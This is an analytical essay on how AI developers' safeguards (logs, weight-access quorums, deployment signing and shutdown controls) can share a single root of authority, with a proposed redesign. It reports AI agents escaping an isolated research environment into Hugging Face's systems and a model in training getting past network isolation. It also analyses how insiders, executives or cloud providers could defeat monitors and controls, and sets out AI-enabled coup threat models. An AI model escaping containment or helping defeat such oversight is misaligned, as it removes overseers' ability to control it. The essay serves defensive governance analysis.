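In November 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, according to five people familiar with the company. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

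OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only some of its code and not its model weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The article does not mention any outside check of the separation.

An engineer who can read the deployment gate's code may learn where the gate is weak, but can't necessarily approve a release. Storing weights and code separately doesn't separate authority over them if one identity administrator can grant access to both. OpenAI didn't say in its reply whether one administrator can.

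A break-in at OpenAI is better evidence that logins led from one system to another. The security company Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July three of its researchers had broken into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and gained access to some internal systems, including the shared repository. Ideally, an account for a public product would have no connection to the company's own code. Reuters didn't explain how the researchers got from the accounts to the code, so the accounts may have given them only initial access. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

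The same article also reported that a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had entered Anthropic's systems in late October and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as including business contacts and basic account records. On November 3 OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would test its own defences, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Such testing could show whether safeguards share a point of failure, if the testers look for one and OpenAI publishes their findings.

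### Who administers OpenAI's layers?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this partly through weaknesses in what CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* calls "shared research infrastructure". This wording suggests that the containment relied on systems that also served other purposes, but it doesn't show whether the monitoring used the same systems or credentials.

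*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes how OpenAI now uses several layers of protection to "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". During research, the company runs models in sandboxes (restricted environments for running software) inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. Separate systems monitor what the models do. OpenAI's advisory group may review judgements about whether these protections are sufficient, and the board's committee oversees them. The overview does not identify who administers the layers. A committee can correctly conclude that four layers are sufficient for a model without knowing whether one engineer's account configures them all.

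Some evidence suggests that network isolation and monitoring can fail separately. In September 2026 a model in training got past its network isolation and reached the internet. OpenAI said its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company also replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That test was easier than detecting a new attack, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. Neither case involved an administrator who could have switched the monitoring off.

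OpenAI has also deliberately built one shared dependency. *Control Room*, which it announced in November 2026, is a central service for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. OpenAI requires each research job that uses AI agents to have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough.
2. When a researcher starts the job, Control Room gives it an ID.
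3. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether that ID still has permission.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it sends Control Room the ID, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.

The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, which OpenAI hopes to eliminate. If Control Room goes down, the models refuse every request.

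A central shutdown service makes sense because OpenAI's research jobs are numerous and change constantly, so a control built into each one would be easy to leave out or break. But whoever administers Control Room could halt the company's research or keep a dangerous job running after a monitor had ordered it to stop. A separate record of the monitor's order would guard against this by letting someone other than the administrator compare it with what Control Room did. CIOL noted that OpenAI had not published independent tests of the system or figures for how often it had used it.

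In September, OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of AI agents' activity in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guideline covered one stage of training, and nobody outside the company has confirmed that OpenAI follows it.

In December 2024, an OpenAI monitoring tool failed together with the systems it measured. The new service, installed to collect data on the company's computing clusters, overloaded the clusters' control plane within four minutes. ChatGPT and other products were unavailable or degraded for more than four hours, according to the times in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*.

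### Clouds and AI agents

Like any other cloud customer, a developer that runs models on another company's cloud also has to count the provider among those who could defeat its safeguards. OpenAI lists "cloud perimeters" among the barriers around its research, so part of its isolation may consist of settings in a provider's control plane.

AI agents are a newer dependency. OpenAI staff can let models used within the company access Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems also sort almost all the company's security alerts before a person sees them. Some alerts now trigger limited automatic responses, though people still make the most consequential decisions.

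An agent with its own credentials resembles a service account, but it can choose its next step. An agent can also make existing permissions more useful to a dishonest employee. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing reported by Reuters, he had used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If the allegations are true, he did not need administrator's rights, because the tool searched on his behalf. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

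Suppose the invented AI company uses one copy of a model to sort alerts from the log, a second to check new versions at the deployment gate, and a third to manage staff accounts. Each copy has its own service account with narrow permissions, so a list of accounts would show three separate operators. But all three are likely to share blind spots, like the AI-written programs that made the same mistake about circles. Anyone who can change the model's training or instructions could influence all three at once, and the Grok changes show that a single employee may be able to do this.

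Human review helps only if the reviewer judges independently. Citing the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, Help Net Security described how an agent submits its code with its own explanation of what the code does, and the reviewer tends to accept the explanation. Over time, agents also write more of the tests and documents that reviewers use to decide what is normal, so an agent's blind spot could end up in the tests meant to find it. The analysis is a hazard analysis of a generic developer and does not measure how often these problems occur.

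AI developers increasingly use internal models to help build and monitor their successors, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. If one model helps write the next model's code and also monitors it for misbehaviour, a single flaw in the first model could weaken both the new model and the check on it.

### A leader needs no stolen key

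The threat considered so far has mostly been a thief, who has to obtain someone else's authority. A company's leader may already have that authority. If four administrators each control one safeguard but all four must obey the same executive, the smallest disabling set is that executive alone, who can order all four safeguards disabled without logging in.

People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. They could have AI systems built with secret loyalties that survive into later generations of those systems. Or they could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for weapons development,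 hacking or political strategy.

Shared authority matters to each of these. A leader who wants to insert a secret loyalty into a model has to get past whoever reviews the training code, and one who wants exclusive use of it has to control who can log in and what the log records. The authors therefore recommend security that is "robust against senior executives". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a company could accumulate power undetected by using its best models internally. It proposes tiered access and two separate oversight bodies, and acknowledges that outsiders know very little about how companies use their models internally.

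Davidson and his co-authors wrote that all three risks require AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, and that experts disagree about when or whether it will arrive. Their argument also rests on scenarios rather than past cases, since nobody has attempted such a coup.

Even with very capable AI, a company's leader has no army. He would need allies in the state, or weapons his systems could build or take over. However, according to the paper, past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces could not intervene. That reply is more persuasive for a country whose military has already replaced many soldiers with AI. Rivals with similar models could also help defend against an attempt. A single leading project would be much more dangerous, according to the paper, but the risk remains serious with several.

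A more practical objection is that a leader who intends to seize power could first remove the safeguards. The paper concedes this for many of its proposals, but answers that a leader can't cancel government oversight alone, and that some leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see an easy opportunity. This seems right for a leader who moves slowly and opportunistically, but it is less reassuring about one who plans ahead and controls hiring.

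Safeguards against executives also have a drawback, since executives are legally responsible for the company and may need to act quickly in an emergency. One compromise is to let a leader stop a model without approval but require other people's consent to release it or change who has access. The public frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues examined specify who can widen a model's use but not who can narrow it.

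There is a case for limiting leaders even without the threat of a coup, because a leader could order a change to a chatbot's instructions that alters what it tells all of its users. Today an employee who objects can refuse, resign or go to a reporter, as some of OpenAI's staff did. That protection weakens as companies have AI agents that follow the leader's instructions administer their systems.

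## How could an AI deployment give each safeguard a separate root of authority?

The hypothetical AI company can keep single sign-on for ordinary work and still remove its four safeguards from the identity administrator's control. Each safeguard needs a root of authority that he can't access, with its own way of recovering lost access. Suppose the company runs its model on its own machines in a rented data centre, while staff logins, email and office files stay in the cloud.

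### A live copy of the log

Each machine that runs the model sends a record of every request to an outside auditor as it answers. The auditor keeps the records in write-once storage, which its own staff run with its own logins, so the identity administrator can alter only the company's copy.

The records contain customers' conversations, which companies are reluctant to share. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its internal systems, but NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that customer data was excluded. The invented company could let the auditor read only the account, time, model version and length of each exchange. It would encrypt the text and leave the key with a law firm, which would decrypt particular records for an investigation. The auditor would notice an account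 making 10,000 requests overnight, but would miss a single request for help with a weapon.

The auditor also becomes a target. METR (2026) describes how it protects confidential material: its systems prompt for confirmation of new logins, it tests its security at least once a year, and it escalates alerts that stay unresolved for 12 hours. A 12-hour delay would be slow for a live log, though, since a thief could copy most of it in that time.

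Government customers may refuse even a partial record. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that government contracts often require the developer to retain no data. It proposes that governments log their own use of AI, treat the logs as federal records and automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee, which would make another branch of government the outside holder.

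### Weights that open for two of three people

The store that holds the weights lets a person copy them only if two of three keyholders approve: the head of infrastructure, the head of security and a partner at the law firm. It checks their hardware keys against its own list and never uses the staff directory. Changing the list also takes two approvals, so a help desk can't make someone a keyholder by resetting a password. The store reports each approval to the auditor.

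OpenAI and Anthropic already have rules of this kind. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people must authorise access to its model weights. The redesign adds a third, outside approver and keeps all three approvers' logins out of the main administrator's control.

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. The third should hold against criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer that announces its level describes how strong its defences are, but outsiders still can't tell how many people could disable them. The report expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level, and those agencies could also gain authority over the safeguards.

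The machines that run the model need the weights whenever they restart, often at night, so they can't wait for a quorum. Instead, a protected chip in each machine unlocks the weights only if the machine has started approved software, much as in confidential computing. The security of the weights therefore also depends on whoever approves the software.

### Changes that need an outside signature

Each machine holds the public half of a signing key and uses it to check the signature on every model, system prompt and piece of software before loading it. An outside testing organisation keeps the private half on a device in its own office and signs each version after testing it. A new version doesn't load without that signature, even if the head of infrastructure installs it. This check would have blocked the change an employee made to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, unless the employee could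 also reconfigure the machines.

The SolarWinds intruders sometimes added a trusted key when they couldn't steal one, so the chips should accept a new key only if the old key or a spare has signed it. The tester can keep the spare in a bank vault that two of its officers must open together.

Apple already runs something similar for private AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes a fingerprint of its server software in a transparency log, and the phone encrypts a request only for servers that can prove they run software from the log. The customer's phone does the checking, so an administrator in Apple's data centre can't switch it off, whereas the invented company does the checking on machines that it owns and could replace. One weakness of Apple's arrangement is that Apple also writes the phone's software.

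The tester gains an awkward power over what the model tells people. If the company's leaders want the chatbot to treat the media as biased, as xAI's did in July 2025, it is debatable whether an outsider should be able to refuse. The contract could limit refusals to listed dangers and otherwise require the tester only to publish whatever it signs. The company could then still give a political instruction, but users would know about it.

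### A stop control with its own lock

Opening a relay in the data centre cuts the machines off from the network. Duty engineers open it with hardware keys that the relay checks itself, so it works even when the company's login system is down. The head of operations keeps the list of accepted keys. The landlord's staff can also cut the power if a named person at the company phones them with a code word. This gives the landlord little new authority, since it could already turn off the electricity.

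| Safeguard | Root of authority | Recovery route | If a holder is absent | What a holder could abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of model use | Outside auditor | Auditor's own procedure; the company has a second copy | Machines store records for a day, after which nobody may copy the weights | Leaking usage patterns, raising false alarms |
| Access control on weights | Any two of three keyholders | Spare keys; two holders appoint a successor | The other two can approve | Approving a theft, or refusing the company its own model |
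| Deployment gate | Testing organisation | Spare key in a bank vault | The current version keeps running | Delaying releases, interfering with content |
| Shutdown control | Head of operations for the relay; landlord for the power | New keys registered in person at the relay | The other route still works | Stopping the service without good reason |

### Counting the disabling set again

Nobody can now defeat any of the four safeguards alone, so the company has to list the groups that could. Hiding something from the log takes the auditor and someone who can alter the company's copy, such as the head of security. Defeating the safeguard on the weights takes two keyholders. Defeating the gate takes the tester and someone to install what the gate signs, and defeating the stop control takes the head of operations and the landlord. The smallest group that could defeat all four consists of the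 auditor, the tester, the landlord and the heads of security, infrastructure and operations.

That answer is wrong because it overlooks the software on the machines, and three members would be enough. A dishonest tester could sign a program that sends false records to the log and copies the weights to a stranger. The head of operations could install it, and he and the landlord could then disable the stop control.

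The company can close most of this gap by requiring the auditor as well as the tester to sign the software that runs the model, which changes less often than the model's instructions. The smallest set is then the tester, the auditor, the landlord and the head of operations.

| What the group wants | Smallest set before | Smallest set after |
|---|---|---|
| To disable all four safeguards | 1 (identity administrator) | 4 (tester, auditor, landlord, head of operations) |
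| To copy the weights, even if others find out | 1 (any custodian) | 2 (two keyholders) |
| To copy the weights unnoticed | 1 (identity administrator) | 3 (head of security, another keyholder, auditor) |
| To release an unapproved version | 1 (identity administrator) | 2 (tester, somebody to install it) |
| To keep the model running after a stop order | 1 (identity administrator) | 2 (head of operations, landlord) |

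The identity administrator can still help an attacker, for example by taking over the account of an engineer who installs software, but the administrator now needs an accomplice who holds a key.

### Could an embedded evaluator hold a key?

In 2026 developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the most extensive. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

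Neither Infobae nor NDTV said whose accounts METR's team uses, but people who work with internal tools on company computers almost certainly log in through the company's identity provider. If so, the administrators who opened METR's accounts can close or restrict them, and may be able to see what the team reads and writes. METR's access would then share a root of authority with the systems it examines.

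Closing the accounts would not erase what METR had already learned. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic also decides what falls within those categories, but METR may publicly dispute a redaction. METR could presumably also announce that Anthropic had shut it out, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep the accounts open.

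A month before these terms came out, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not. Gyges wrote that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and he quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He is right that METR can't stop anything, but his doubts about its independence fit less well with its record. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

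METR can also see more than it used to. METR says the private evidence for its review of a 2025 report consisted of internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers and interviews. An evaluator with an employee's access can search for documents that nobody thought to offer. The auditor in the redesign would see much less of the company's work, but would still have its copy of the log after a dispute.

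OpenAI's version is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, 2026. They are short pilots with an agreed scope and no access to Slack, and none includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure made it easy for the company to hide things.

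Under OpenAI's rules, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. An assessor with an outside copy of the log that OpenAI couldn't edit could often check an employee's claim without asking the company.

A keyholder's financial ties to the company matter as much as access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic funds the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. The same test would suit keyholders, and it would count against the law firm in the redesign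 if the company were one of its largest clients.

### What an audit law could add

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, so a bank that locked one out would be breaking the law, whereas METR's right of entry comes from an agreement with the company it examines.

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't change this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary, and Tom's Guide noted that companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what reaches the public. State law offers limited help so far. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but as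 enacted it did not require them to give any assessor access.

A law could be a separate root of authority if it took the granting and recovery powers away from the company. For example, it could require a regulator's consent before a developer dismissed its auditor, list the records the auditor must receive, and impose a daily fine while the auditor's access was blocked. The fine would be the recovery route, since a regulator can't reset a password on a company's systems but can pressure the company to restore access. The state could misuse this by choosing a friendly auditor or by using the auditor's copy of the log for surveillance, which is another reason to keep the text of conversations encrypted. Anthropic has set December 15, 2026 as its target for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes.

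### The chief executive gives an order

The chief executive can tell the heads of infrastructure and security to approve a copy of the weights, and dismiss them if they refuse. Those two make a quorum, so the access control on the weights gives no protection against the chief executive. The company can fix this by giving the head of security's key to a second outsider, such as its insurer. Any two keyholders would then include at least one whom the chief executive doesn't employ.

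Defeating any of the other three safeguards already requires an outsider. Disabling all four still takes four people, because the chief executive just takes the place of the head of operations, the one employee in the original group.

The leader can also end the outside auditor's and tester's contracts. The contracts could require 90 days' notice, with a copy to the board, and let the auditor and tester keep their keys until the notice period ends. Even then, the machines would not accept a new tester's key until the old tester had signed it. The leader could wait out the notice or replace the machines, but the board would have three months to ask why. Forethought argues, in discussing coups, that a leader will find it harder to remove protections if they work efficiently and others are convinced of the reasons for them.

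The keyholders should also be people, because people can refuse an order. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during the country's 2024 constitutional crisis, according to Forethought's policy article.

### The company builds a second system

The log, the gate and the stop control are attached to particular machines, so the two keyholders who can approve a copy of the weights can bypass every safeguard by moving the weights to other machines. This is the most damaging objection because it cuts the effective number from four to two.

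The training machines are even more exposed, because they produce the weights before any quorum guards them. Unless they encrypt each new model for the weights store as soon as it exists, a single engineer with access to those machines could steal it. The design also doesn't stop a company with enough money from training another model without safeguards.

The auditor still has a record that two named people approved a copy. It can also look for a second system serving the public by asking the company's chatbot an ordinary question from an anonymous account and checking that the question appears in the log. If the question is missing, some other system is answering. This test wouldn't find a second system that only insiders use. Finding that would take someone inside the company, and METR's six researchers are better placed to do that than any log holder.

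### The holders share a cloud

Outsiders can be independent of the company and still depend on its suppliers. If the tester and the auditor both moved their signing keys into one cloud provider's key service, and the company used the same provider for staff logins, an intruder who controlled the provider could sign a tampered program with both keys and install it through an engineer's account. The provider, the head of operations and the landlord would then make three members instead of four. The provider could also delete the auditor's copy of the log.

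The relay and the power switch survive because neither depends on the cloud. The fourth member can be restored if just one signatory keeps its key on a device in its own office. The company would have to put this in the contract and check it every year, since a small nonprofit has good reason to move to a cheaper service and might not think to mention it.

### Urgent fixes have to wait

If the tester and the auditor are each unavailable 5% of the time, about 10% of software changes will have to wait for one of them. Many emergencies don't need a new signature, though, because staff can stop the model, block an abusive account or return to a recent version that already has valid signatures. The tester can also sign a few fallbacks in advance, such as a more cautious set of instructions or an older, less capable model.

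The objection holds when every signed version shares a newly discovered flaw. The company must then either keep running a flawed version or stop the service until both signatories have reviewed the repair. It could let the head of operations install an unsigned repair for 24 hours, but an intruder who took over his account could use the same exception to copy the weights. Stopping is the better choice for most chatbots. A hospital that relies on the model would need a second supplier, or signatories who promise to answer within an hour and charge more for it.
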